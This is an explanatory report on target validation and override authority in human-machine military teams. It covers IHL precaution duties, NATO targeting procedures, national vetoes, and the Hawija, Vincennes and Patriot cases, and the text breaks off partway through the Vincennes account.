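# Who Validates Targets and Who Can Override the System in Human-Machine Military Teams

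## What target validation and override mean, and what the law of war requires

Target validation is the formal step in which military staff check a proposed target against the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may shoot. An override is a human act that rejects, stops or reverses a computer system's recommendation, warning or impending action. Both have become harder to organise as armed forces hand parts of targeting to software. Some systems propose or rank targets for people to consider. Others, once switched on, find and fire at targets themselves. Either way, a force has to decide who confirms that a target is lawful, who can halt the attack, and whether these should be the same people.

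International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, imposes duties of care that bear on both target validation and override. It gives much less guidance on who should do these jobs.

### One strike, from proposal to impact

Suppose a coalition is fighting an enemy that fires rockets from around a town. Software at the coalition's headquarters compares drone video, satellite images and intercepted phone signals, and marks a warehouse as a likely rocket store. People have at least seven chances to confirm or stop the strike before a bomb hits the warehouse two days later.

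1. An analyst opens the proposal, looks at the images behind it, and forwards or rejects it.
2. A second intelligence officer checks how old and how trustworthy the sources are, and can send the file back.
3. A validation panel, with a lawyer present, decides whether the warehouse is a military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack on it.
4. The target engagement authority, the person empowered to approve an attack on that target, approves or refuses. A red card holder, who represents one country in the coalition, can still forbid the use of that country's aircraft.
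5. An hour before the strike the software issues a warning: new phone signals suggest that families have moved into the building. A duty officer holds the attack or dismisses the warning.
6. The aircrew arrive, study the building through their own camera, and decide whether it is the warehouse in the file and still looks like a rocket store.
7. The crew release a laser-guided bomb. For perhaps half a minute they can still steer it into an empty field.

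The panel works from a file and may never see the building as it stands on the day of the attack. The crew see the building but little of the intelligence that led them there, and they have the least time of anyone involved.

### Validation, verification, positive identification and approval

Four terms for confirming a target are easy to confuse. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) distinguishes them by following a target through NATO doctrine.

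Validation happens at headquarters, where reviewers judge the target as described in its file, and it may take place days or weeks before an attack. Approval is a command decision to go ahead. A commander can decline to approve a valid target because the bomb is needed elsewhere. Positive identification comes just before the attack, when the people about to fire confirm that the person or object in view is the validated target. NATO's definition requires "reasonable certainty" that the person or object is a valid military objective.

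Target verification is a legal duty broader than any of these steps. The attacker must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective. Validation fulfils only part of this duty, because the facts can change after the panel has met. Sari cites an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit inside has deployed elsewhere. A validated entry on a target list would then be out of date, however careful the original review.

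Sari cites the targeting scholar Merel Ekelhof, who observes that a crew may formally achieve positive identification through a single intelligence source that does not establish that the object is a lawful target. For example, a phone signal can confirm that a house is the intended one without showing that it is lawful to bomb.

### Four kinds of override

People use "override" for several different acts in the imagined strike. The analyst who discards the software's proposal *rejects a recommendation*. This is the easiest kind of override, since nobody has yet committed an aircraft to the target or staked their reputation on it. The red card holder who objects after the commander has agreed *vetoes an approved attack*, which requires recognised authority to challenge a superior's decision. The crew who steer the falling bomb into a field *abort a weapon in flight*.

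Aborting an attack depends on the weapon as well as the operator's nerve. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006), Jean-François Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a NATO pilot in the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia who had already launched a weapon at an enemy radar when he noticed a church close by. He steered the weapon away from the target and it exploded in the woods, which he could not have done with an unguided bomb.

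The duty officer who dismisses the alert about families in the warehouse *sets aside a system's warning*. This is also a human overruling a machine, but it allows force to proceed, whereas rejection, veto and abort prevent it. The override removes a safeguard if the warning was right, though the officer has done the job well if it was a false alarm. An assurance that operators can override a system is therefore worth little unless it is clear what they would be overriding and whether that would prevent force or allow it.

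Override authority, the recognised power of a given person to override, also differs from the technical means of overriding. A red card holder has the authority but probably no control over a bomb already in the air, while a junior operator may have an abort switch within reach but be under orders not to use it.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out three principles of IHL that apply to every attack, with their treaty sources. *Distinction* permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object such as the warehouse is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military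 advantage in the circumstances at the time.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could foresee from the information reasonably available. *Precautions in attack* are the practical measures an attacker takes to apply the other two principles. Most of the law relevant to validation and override concerns these precautions.

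The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Article 57(2)(a) then places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would be disproportionate. Other provisions cover advance warnings to civilians and the choice between several possible targets.

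### Who must verify, and how hard they must try

When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that the duties in Article 57(2) could realistically fall only on high commanders. Sari reports that state practice has since moved away from that view. The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and its test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack proceeds. The commander in the imagined strike plainly meets that test, as does an aircrew free to choose the moment of release. The analyst who forwards the software's proposal is a harder case, because the analyst has real influence over what gets attacked but may have no discretion over the attack itself.

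"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. In deciding whether to gather more information, an attacker may weigh the danger to its own troops and the other demands on its drones and analysts. Quéguiner adds that no state has to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but each must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it.

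This makes verification a duty of conduct rather than of result. The negotiators considered a stricter draft, which said attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military objectives, but rejected it as unrealistic. A strike that kills civilians through an honest mistake is therefore not automatically a breach. Hitting a military objective by luck does not excuse an attacker who never checked. In Quéguiner's view, a raid on mere suspicion itself violates the principle of distinction.

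Sari collects states' differing views on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Under Norway's manual, the target must be more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation, while Britain gives a potential target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. Under an ICRC commentary, even slight doubt would require the attacker to seek more information, a standard that many lawyers reject because intelligence in war is hardly ever complete. Sari favours a threshold that varies with the military advantage at stake and the risk posed by a misidentification. If that is correct, no single software confidence score can serve as the legal threshold for every attack.

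### The duty to cancel or suspend

Unlike the duty to verify, Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must act. It provides only that the attack "shall be cancelled or suspended". Quéguiner reads this as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, learns something the planners did not know. An aircrew sent to destroy a command centre who find a red cross on its roof must hold off, report what they see and ask for confirmation. They may not bomb it unless new information supports treating it as a target.

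The same duty applies at headquarters. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, since Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. The planners suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to check. Its pilot reported a mix of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the suspension but notes that the planners might still be liable, because they should have had these doubts before the first wave.

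Some lawyers would not require those who carry out an attack to judge its proportionality. Michael Bothe and two co-authors, whom Quéguiner discusses, point out that one tank driver cannot weigh the value of destroying every bridge on a river, and that a large operation would fall apart if each crew stopped to debate it. This argument has some force, since the driver does not know the plan. But Quéguiner answers that a driver who sees fleeing civilians take shelter beneath the bridge cannot assume that the planners allowed for them, and must at least pause and ask. Quéguiner's reading seems better, since Article 57(2)(b) would add little if only the planners' original knowledge counted. The drafters gave a similar reason for dealing separately with the people who launch an attack: the planners' observations may have been partly wrong, or circumstances may have changed.

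However, the duty begins only when a problem "becomes apparent", which may never happen for someone who sees the target only as a map symbol on a screen.

### Which states these rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified it. Their equivalent duties come from customary law, which consists of general practices that states accept as legally binding. In its study of customary law, the ICRC pairs Article 57 with Rules 15 to 21. Rule 16 contains the duty to verify targets, and Rule 19 contains the duty to cancel or suspend attacks.

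Customary law also matters because the Protocol covers international armed conflicts, while many wars are between a state and an armed group. The lawyer Renato Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify is likely customary in both kinds of conflict. The United States includes verification measures in its law of war manual, starting with reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. A state that has not ratified the Protocol can therefore dispute the details of the duty, but it can hardly dispute that an attacker has to check its targets.

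### The four elements of verification

Article 57 treats verification as a single act, but Sari breaks it into four elements, which makes it possible to ask who did what in a given attack.

- *Gathering information* about the possible target and the situation around it.
- *Assessing the reliability* of that information: its age, its sources, the chance that the enemy has planted it.
- *Legal characterisation*, the judgement that the person or object is a military objective and that no other rule protects it.
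- *Confirming the individual target*, which Sari calls individuation: establishing that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the earlier steps concerned.

In the imagined strike, the software and the analyst gather information, the second intelligence officer assesses it, the panel characterises the warehouse, and the crew confirm it, so no single person verifies the target. The duty to verify continues until the last element is complete, because it applies to the particular object under attack and not to a category. Sari points out that someone can know mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

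A failure in one element is hard to correct in another. If the panel has mistaken a grain store for a rocket store, the crew may positively identify the building they were sent to hit and still strike a grain store.

With targeting software, people make some of the decisive choices before any operator sees a proposal. Wolf considers systems that sort people or objects into targets and non-targets. Before such a system classifies anyone, someone must decide which class of people or objects the force may lawfully attack, then how to sort individuals into that class, then which features the sorting will rely on. Wolf argues that precautions apply at each of these stages, so a conscientious human check at the end does not discharge the duty if an earlier choice was careless and a better one was feasible.

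### Approval before action, and supervision with a veto

A decision-support system informs a targeting decision but applies no force itself. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the danger from the weapon as direct, because a false identification leads to an attack unless something prevents it. The danger from decision support is indirect, because a person must first believe the false output and act on it.

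A single machine can operate on either side of the boundary, as Blanchard and Bruun show with the American Patriot air defence missile system. In manual mode, a human operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected; in auto-fire mode, the system engages it independently of the operator. An operator who hesitates because they are confused, distracted or slow in effect stops the shot if the system needs approval, but allows it if they only supervise and hold a veto. Approval can also become passive through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

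According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The organisation wants weapons designed to allow this supervision, so that users can monitor the situation and deactivate a weapon in time to meet their duty to cancel or suspend an attack. It also argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse a failure to intervene, because the attacker may have been obliged to use a slower weapon if that would feasibly have let someone intervene and reduce civilian harm.

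A deeper disagreement, which also divides states negotiating at the United Nations, is over whether a machine may do any of the legal checking. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they must do so for every possible strike before activation. Sari objects that at activation there is not yet an individual target to verify. He argues that the system must therefore be allowed to do that last check itself, or no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. His argument about timing is hard to refute, but he accepts a demanding condition: the system must be able to verify its target to the standard that the law sets for people, and humans must be involved where they could feasibly verify it with greater confidence, all else being equal.

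### Whether to separate the two jobs

One reason to give validation and override to different people is to get an independent second look. A person who did not build the file has less invested in it and may see later evidence. But if the validator and the person with override authority both rely on the same software output, the second look may only repeat the first. Separating the roles can also make responsibility easier to trace. Quéguiner finds as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain of decision: an intelligence service answers for unreliable information, and the commander answers for a negligent decision on reliable information.

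One objection to separation is that it can cause delay, and some targets appear suddenly and are gone in minutes. Sari argues that human involvement can slow targeting until little military advantage remains, and that it is not an absolute legal requirement. The other objection is that responsibility can weaken as more people share it. Targeting decisions already pass through many hands, and each person can assume that someone else has done the checking. For example, the crew may trust the panel, the panel may trust the analyst, and the analyst may trust the software because a panel will review its output later.

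IHL requires care from anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, but it does not require a validation office or a separate person with the power to veto. At the conference that adopted Article 57, the ICRC explained that it had deliberately proposed flexible wording so that each party could make the rule more precise to suit the organisation of its own armed forces. A headquarters may divide the work among a dozen posts, while a soldier who opens fire on his own initiative has to do all of it alone.

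## How NATO and US targeting divides the roles among people

The 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, covers two procedures for deciding what to attack. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners already know about and can study in advance. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear, or that the force finally locates, during current operations, typically within a 24-hour period. The doctrine does not apply to close combat or limit self-defence, so a platoon under fire can shoot back without a targeting board's approval.

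### The deliberate cycle

In a NATO operation, governments and senior commanders would settle much of the division of roles before anyone noticed the suspected rocket store. The North Atlantic Council, in which the member governments sit, first approves target sets, which are broad groups of things the force may consider attacking. NATO's sample list includes military supply and storage, which would cover the rocket store, as well as electric power, industry and political leadership. If no approved set fits a target, the commander has to ask for a new one. The operation plan also specifies who may validate targets and who may approve attacks.

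Intelligence staff discover the warehouse and begin to develop it as a target. They open an electronic folder that must cover the warehouse's identification, location, function, significance and description. They then work out how its loss would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate, and they consult lawyers on whether an attack would be lawful. The warehouse goes no further unless a member country or a subordinate command chooses to submit it, so it can be dropped at this stage without a veto.

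The next step is quality control, in which intelligence staff assess whether the folder is accurate and its sources credible. They coordinate this work at least one level of command above the headquarters running the operation. They look for agreement across the intelligence community about what the building does, and may call on specialists with knowledge the original analysts lacked. The warehouse goes on to validation only if the folder meets the standard in the operation plan.

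The Target Validation Board then decides whether the warehouse is a valid target. The operation's commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board reviews the folder and an overview from the intelligence staff of how reliable the sources are. It can put the warehouse on the joint target list or on a restricted list, which is for valid targets that the force may strike only under certain conditions, such as during set hours. Each restriction must specify who can lift it.

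The warehouse might instead belong on the no-strike list of places protected for legal or policy reasons. NATO sets a strict test for when a place loses that protection. An empty hospital that the enemy uses as a command post may become a target, while one that still treats patients keeps its protected status.

After validation, subordinate air, land and naval commands nominate the targets they want to strike in the coming period, and a target that nobody nominates stays on the list without being attacked. Specialists match each nominated target to a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians using an American method, since NATO has none of its own. The doctrine describes the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement of proportionality, not a replacement for it.

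The commander then approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to attack, and can remove the warehouse from it. If the likely civilian harm exceeds the commander's delegated limit, or the target is politically sensitive, the decision passes to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's military operations, and sometimes to the Council, and either can refuse to approve the attack.

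Finally, the aircrew must positively identify the warehouse, which for NATO means confirming both its function and its location. If they cannot confirm both, they should not attack. They also cannot use the target list as an excuse, because lower commanders keep their legal responsibilities after headquarters validates and approves a target.

These checks are less independent than they look. The same commander can chair the board that validates the warehouse and then approve the attack on it. NATO also allows its targeting coordination board to validate targets and, if the commander delegates the power, to approve the draft attack list. Roles are more firmly separated between staff branches, with intelligence officers leading quality control and operations officers leading validation. If the folder is wrong, the intelligence staff one level up are probably the most likely to notice, because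 they have the expertise to question it and are less invested in the attack.

### Vetting the intelligence, validating the target

American targeting staff distinguish *vetting* from *validation*. Vetting uses the expertise of the wider national intelligence community to test the intelligence and analysis behind a target, according to an article by Loren Voss that Sari quotes. The legal check is part of validation. NATO's quality control is roughly equivalent to American vetting.

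A target can pass one test and fail the other. Analysts may be right that the enemy parks its tanks at a certain depot, and the board may still refuse the target because the rules of engagement forbid attacks in that district. The board may also reason correctly that a rocket store is a military objective when the informant who reported the rockets made them up, and more careful legal review would not uncover the lie.

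NATO's definition of validation overlaps slightly with the earlier check, because it includes the accuracy and credibility of the sources. But the board learns about the sources from the intelligence staff's overview, so unless its members ask to see the underlying intelligence, they rely on the earlier check rather than repeat it.

The same dependence limits the military lawyer. Under NATO doctrine, legal advisers should take part from the beginning of the process, and they review targets against IHL, the rules of engagement and the relevant domestic law. The commander makes the decision and can proceed over a lawyer's objection. The objection does go on record, since NATO calls for formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, especially during target development and final approval. Lawyers can also request more intelligence before they give an opinion. This may be their most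 useful power, because their opinion on the warehouse depends on the facts in its folder.

### Why no single stage completes the duty to verify

Sari maps the four elements of verification onto the deliberate cycle. The table follows his account and adds what each stage leaves unsettled.

| Stage | Element of verification | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and development | Gathering information; first legal assessment | Whether the sources are right |
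| Quality control | Assessing reliability | Whether the target is lawful |
| Validation | Legal characterisation | Whether the facts will still hold on the day |
| Commander's approval | A second look at the legal characterisation | Whether the real building matches the folder |
| Positive identification | Confirming the individual target | Errors in the folder that the crew cannot see |

Only positive identification connects the target folder to an actual building, so the duty to verify the target remains incomplete until that step. When munitions select their own targets after launch, the weapon performs part of it. Positive identification is also not enough on its own. A crew overhead can check the warehouse's location fairly easily, but the evidence of its function may be crates behind a closed door. The crew largely has to rely on headquarters for that information.

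Headquarters, in turn, may be relying on old facts, and several national manuals address this problem. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, which Sari cites, a force must still verify a target that is on an approved list. It must have sufficiently current intelligence and keep reassessing the target until the attack. Norway also requires forces that lose sight of a person to identify that person again. The British manual calls for constant review of target lists, and the ICRC considers that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own.

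The commander's approval can catch an outdated validation only if someone has updated the target folder since the board reviewed it. Otherwise the commander reads the same description the board read and has no new evidence. NATO includes ensuring "continued" compliance with the law as part of validation, but database managers, intelligence staff and the coordination board share the work of keeping target information up to date, so a lapse is easy to miss. Validation in this broad sense, which includes keeping targets current, failed before the strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

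### Dynamic targeting puts validation and approval in one decision

If a drone spots a lorry leaving the warehouse with what look like rockets under a tarpaulin, there is no time to convene a board. NATO's procedure for such cases, dynamic targeting, has seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

Staff find the lorry and decide whether it deserves attention. They fix its position and estimate how long they have to strike it. They then track it continuously and watch for civilians. In the step called *target*, they check the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon, and the target engagement authority approves or refuses the attack. The remaining steps are to strike the lorry, exploit any opportunity the strike creates, and assess the results.

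Sari observes that the deliberate cycle divides decisions between the validation board and the commander, while the target step compresses them into one. Often one cell performs all the verification tasks, one right after another. Anyone who misreads the lorry at the start is likely to be sitting near the person who approves the attack, and both will be looking at the same video.

How much separation of roles the force loses depends on whether the target was already on the joint target list. Some dynamic targets were, but planners had not scheduled them or could not find them in time. These still benefit from the earlier quality control and validation if their folders are current. The lorry has no folder, so staff must develop, validate and prioritise it while it drives away. US joint doctrine from 2018, which Sari quotes, acknowledges that staff might not characterise such targets in the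 same detail before a strike.

Time-sensitive targeting most obviously removes the people at a higher headquarters who would have questioned the target folder, and it may also remove the lawyer. NATO expects the staff who manage the deliberate cycle to include, at a minimum, intelligence, operations and legal representatives. For the cells that handle time-sensitive targets, the minimum is experts in fires (the coordination of weapons), intelligence and targeting. The doctrine elsewhere expects legal advice throughout, so a well-run cell should have a lawyer within reach, but a commander could meet the minimum without one.

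NATO tries to recover some of the lost deliberation by making decisions in advance. The commander prepares a matrix of time-sensitive targets that sets out who may approve an attack on each kind, how much collateral damage they may accept, and who must contribute to positive identification. In the doctrine's sample matrix, the component command, such as the air headquarters, can approve an attack on a high-threat surface-to-air missile. An attack on a loaded ballistic missile launcher needs approval from the operation's commander, and an attack on an enemy national leader needs approval from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. If a loaded launcher comes within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, its entry in the matrix calls for immediate engagement.

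The matrix lets senior officers make part of the judgement in advance, for a whole category of targets. They have already agreed, without time pressure, that a loaded launcher is worth attacking at some risk to civilians. The cell must still establish whether a particular vehicle is a loaded launcher, which is the part of verification that nobody can do in advance. The matrix therefore protects much better against rash priorities than against mistaken identification.

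NATO also favours delegating approval of time-sensitive attacks to the lowest practical level, because a distant commander may answer too late. In close air support, the commander of the troops on the ground can delegate approval to the controller who directs the aircraft. When even dynamic targeting would take too long, the forces in the fight make the whole decision themselves.

Dynamic targeting can be better at confirming that the target under attack is the one the staff studied. Continuous tracking maintains positive identification from the moment staff fix the lorry, whereas the folder on the warehouse may describe the building as it was three weeks ago. However, dynamic targeting is worse at bringing in anyone who might dispute what the staff think the target is.

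### The red card holder

In a coalition, the red card holder's veto is the clearest example of an override held by a separate person. NATO calls the holder the national approval authority. National legal, policy and targeting advisers support the holder, who refers cases beyond their delegated powers to their home government.

The veto holder is more independent than the validation board because they answer to another government and do not need to persuade the coalition commander. They also do not have to show that the attack would be illegal, since national policy may be stricter than IHL.

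A red card, or national veto, withdraws a country's aircraft from an attack but leaves the target on the coalition's list, so the commander may be able to send another country's aircraft instead. How well a country can use its veto also depends on the information its representative has. NATO doctrine gives national representatives access to target lists and targeting studies at the level where they work, but a list does not contain all the intelligence behind each entry. That missing intelligence mattered greatly in 2015, in a coalition that NATO did not command.

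### The Dutch air strike on Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s flying for the US-led coalition bombed a site in the Iraqi town of Hawija where Islamic State was making car bombs. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) reports that 70 or more civilians were killed. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by PAX, the Dutch peace organisation that researched the harm in the town, reports at least 85. The Dutch government kept its role secret for four years, until journalists established it.

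An independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager later investigated why the strike had killed civilians, and the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) received its report on 27 January 2025. The report, by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), describes a targeting sequence much like NATO's. The approval phase alone included a target development working group, a coordination board and an approval board before final approval. The Dutch then took over execution, with two officers mandated to act as red card holder.

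The evidence for the target came from the Americans and their closest intelligence partners. Under the coalition's arrangements, Five Eyes members (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) selected and developed targets, then passed them to other countries to attack. According to Just Security, the commission found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on Hawija and could not verify what the Americans told them. No Dutch military lawyer was present to advise the red card holder.

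A US military inquiry, CENTCOM's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, records that reports had variously identified the strike's target as a bomb factory, a car-bomb factory and a weapons cache. Much of the intelligence behind the nomination was redacted before the inquiry's findings were released, so outsiders can still see little of the original case for the strike.

The Dutch approved the bombing after the Americans advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The red card holder had full authority to refuse but no independent way to judge that advice. In terms of the American distinction, the Dutch could check the proposal against their rules but could not vet the intelligence behind it.

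Most of the error seems to have concerned the expected harm around the target rather than what the target was. The Dutch Cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) still describes it as an Islamic State car-bomb factory, which would ordinarily be a military objective. Footage from the morning after showed that the strike had unintentionally destroyed the whole industrial area and badly damaged the surrounding homes. A red card holder who knew who was living nearby and how far the destruction might spread could have agreed with the legal characterisation of the target and still had good reason to refuse the strike.

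The defence minister at the time, Jeanine Hennis, told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the attack if concerned about the risks. According to Dutch News, the commission found this to be untrue because the weapons were deployed remotely and the pilot had no say. Parliament had therefore heard of two national safeguards, but the pilot could not abort the attack and headquarters lacked the information to use its veto properly.

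Hawija was a planned target that had passed through several boards, unlike the lorry in a dynamic attack, so haste does not explain the failure. The red card holder had nobody to check the intelligence and no lawyer to ask awkward questions, and extra hours would have helped little. The Dutch military had recognised the problem months earlier and written doctrine to address it in late 2014, but Just Security notes that no practical changes followed before the strike.

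The reporting after the strike was also poor. The next morning, while suspicions of civilian deaths were spreading, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" for a question about them on a form, because he had seen no "hard evidence". His answer kept other accountability procedures from starting. The Americans later found civilian harm plausible. Veto holders also need to find out when their approvals turn out badly, or they have no reason to question the next assurance.

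The Dutch military had maintained that the footage was overwritten the next day because it showed nothing important, but the ministry announced in March 2025 that it had turned up at a military base. As a result, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija reopened its inquiry and completed an addendum in January 2026.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted all the recommendations in the commission's original report. In the months after the strike, the Dutch had already put intelligence and legal staff in the right headquarters. The ministry now plans to seek letters of intent from its usual partners to settle questions such as casualty reporting before a coalition forms. But Brekelmans acknowledged that countries outside the Five Eyes will probably remain dependent on others for intelligence.

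This seriously limits the red card but is no reason to give it up. A small country cannot reproduce American surveillance of Iraq, but it can post an analyst who can question a target folder, and it can give the veto holder a lawyer, which is the minimum that Just Security recommends for every state. A red card holder could also refuse a strike when evidence is missing. That would strengthen the veto, but if a country used it often, its partners might stop asking it to fly.

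### Where software now does part of the work

The people in these procedures increasingly work from software output. Sari finds that discovery is especially suited to automation because it involves correlating huge quantities of video, imagery and other intelligence. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, uses image recognition to detect, classify and track objects for analysts. Other tools compare an object's signature with those of known target types, and some reportedly help rank targets. Sari knows of no system that automates the whole selection process.

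*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) identifies target development, capabilities analysis and mission execution as the main stages where armed forces are adopting decision-support systems. Capabilities analysis includes estimating civilian harm, so software can influence the proportionality judgement as well as the choice of target. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) adds target nomination, based on reports about Israeli operations since October 2023. NATO's own targeting system stores target folders and manages target lists, and the alliance depends on member states for some of the automated tools used in advanced target development.

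Sari considers quality control harder to automate because deciding whether to believe a source usually takes qualitative judgement. Software can help by checking whether separate sources agree, for example on whether a phone is at a particular address. But if discovery speeds up and quality control does not, folders will accumulate at the stage that most needs experienced people. A headquarters would then have to hire more of them, attack fewer targets than its software proposes, or spend less time on each folder.

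Dorsey criticises a common assumption that errors in decision-support systems matter little because human oversight can correct them. Part of the concern is that commanders may let a casualty estimate or a fixed ceiling on acceptable civilian deaths replace their own weighing of harm against military advantage. Dorsey accepts that software can sometimes help to protect civilians. Defenders of these tools could also argue that a consistent estimate is better than a tired officer's guess, but this holds only if someone can examine the assumptions behind the estimate. At Hawija, an ally gave the Dutch the decisive assurance that few civilians would be at risk at night, and the Dutch had no means of checking it. An officer who receives a similar assurance from software will be in much the same position unless they can see the data behind it and have time to question it.

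## Air defence crews on USS Vincennes in 1988 and at Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence crews have far less time to question a machine's output than people planning an air strike. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner after giving their captain reports that contradicted the ship's accurate radar data. In 2003 American crews operating Patriot missile batteries made the opposite mistake when they relied on computers that falsely reported incoming missiles, and they destroyed a British and an American aircraft. The automation in both cases was much older than today's targeting software.

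### Who identified, advised and fired on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once with a long-range radar and shares the tracks with other ships. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew in the ship's combat information centre had to do it.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the roles of the air defence crew on USS Vincennes. An identification supervisor queried aircraft electronically and interpreted their replies. An information coordinator passed reports over the ship's internal voice network, and an air coordinator worked the console that assigned weapons to targets. A senior air warfare adviser sat beside the captain, Will Rogers, and made recommendations. Only Rogers and his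 tactical action officer had authority to release weapons. Rogers also sought agreement from the commander of the American task force, who was aboard another ship in Bahrain.

Rogers had weakened this separation of roles when he reorganised his team for the Gulf. He gave much of the air coordinator's work to the adviser, an officer he trusted highly, who also had to report to the task force by radio on both the air and the surface battle. An inexperienced officer took over the air coordinator's console. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the change reasonable when Rogers made it, but concluded that it had "denied a double check" on what the console operators were reporting.

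Under task force guidance, ships also had to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement required positive identification before an attack, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain could therefore fire at an aircraft he could not identify if its behaviour seemed threatening.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

That morning the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired on its helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. American intelligence had warned ships that F-14 fighters had recently moved there and that Iran might attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

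Fogarty's team reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes, recordings and testimony. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a possible F-14 and tagged the track as one |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
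| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Kept issuing warnings; Rogers held his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began to report, late in this minute, that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24:05 | Within 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first of two missiles hit |

All 290 people on board died.

The F-14 label came from an electronic query. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a signal, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The airliner replied throughout with a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use, but the identification supervisor also saw a military code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen but left the query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because the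 query zone did not automatically follow a selected aircraft. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the military code.

One officer jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

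The crew also counted the aircraft's silence against it, though silence was poor evidence of hostile intent. They issued five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international civilian one. Arriving ships had been told in the task force's briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military channel. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot probably was not listening to the civilian channel either, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they addressed.

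### How a climbing aircraft became a descending one

Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. Operators could read the altitude on small displays at their consoles, but the large screens in front of the commanders could not show it in real time. Rogers had his screen set to show the gunboats. He did not usually consult his own console display, because he considered his operators better trained to read it.

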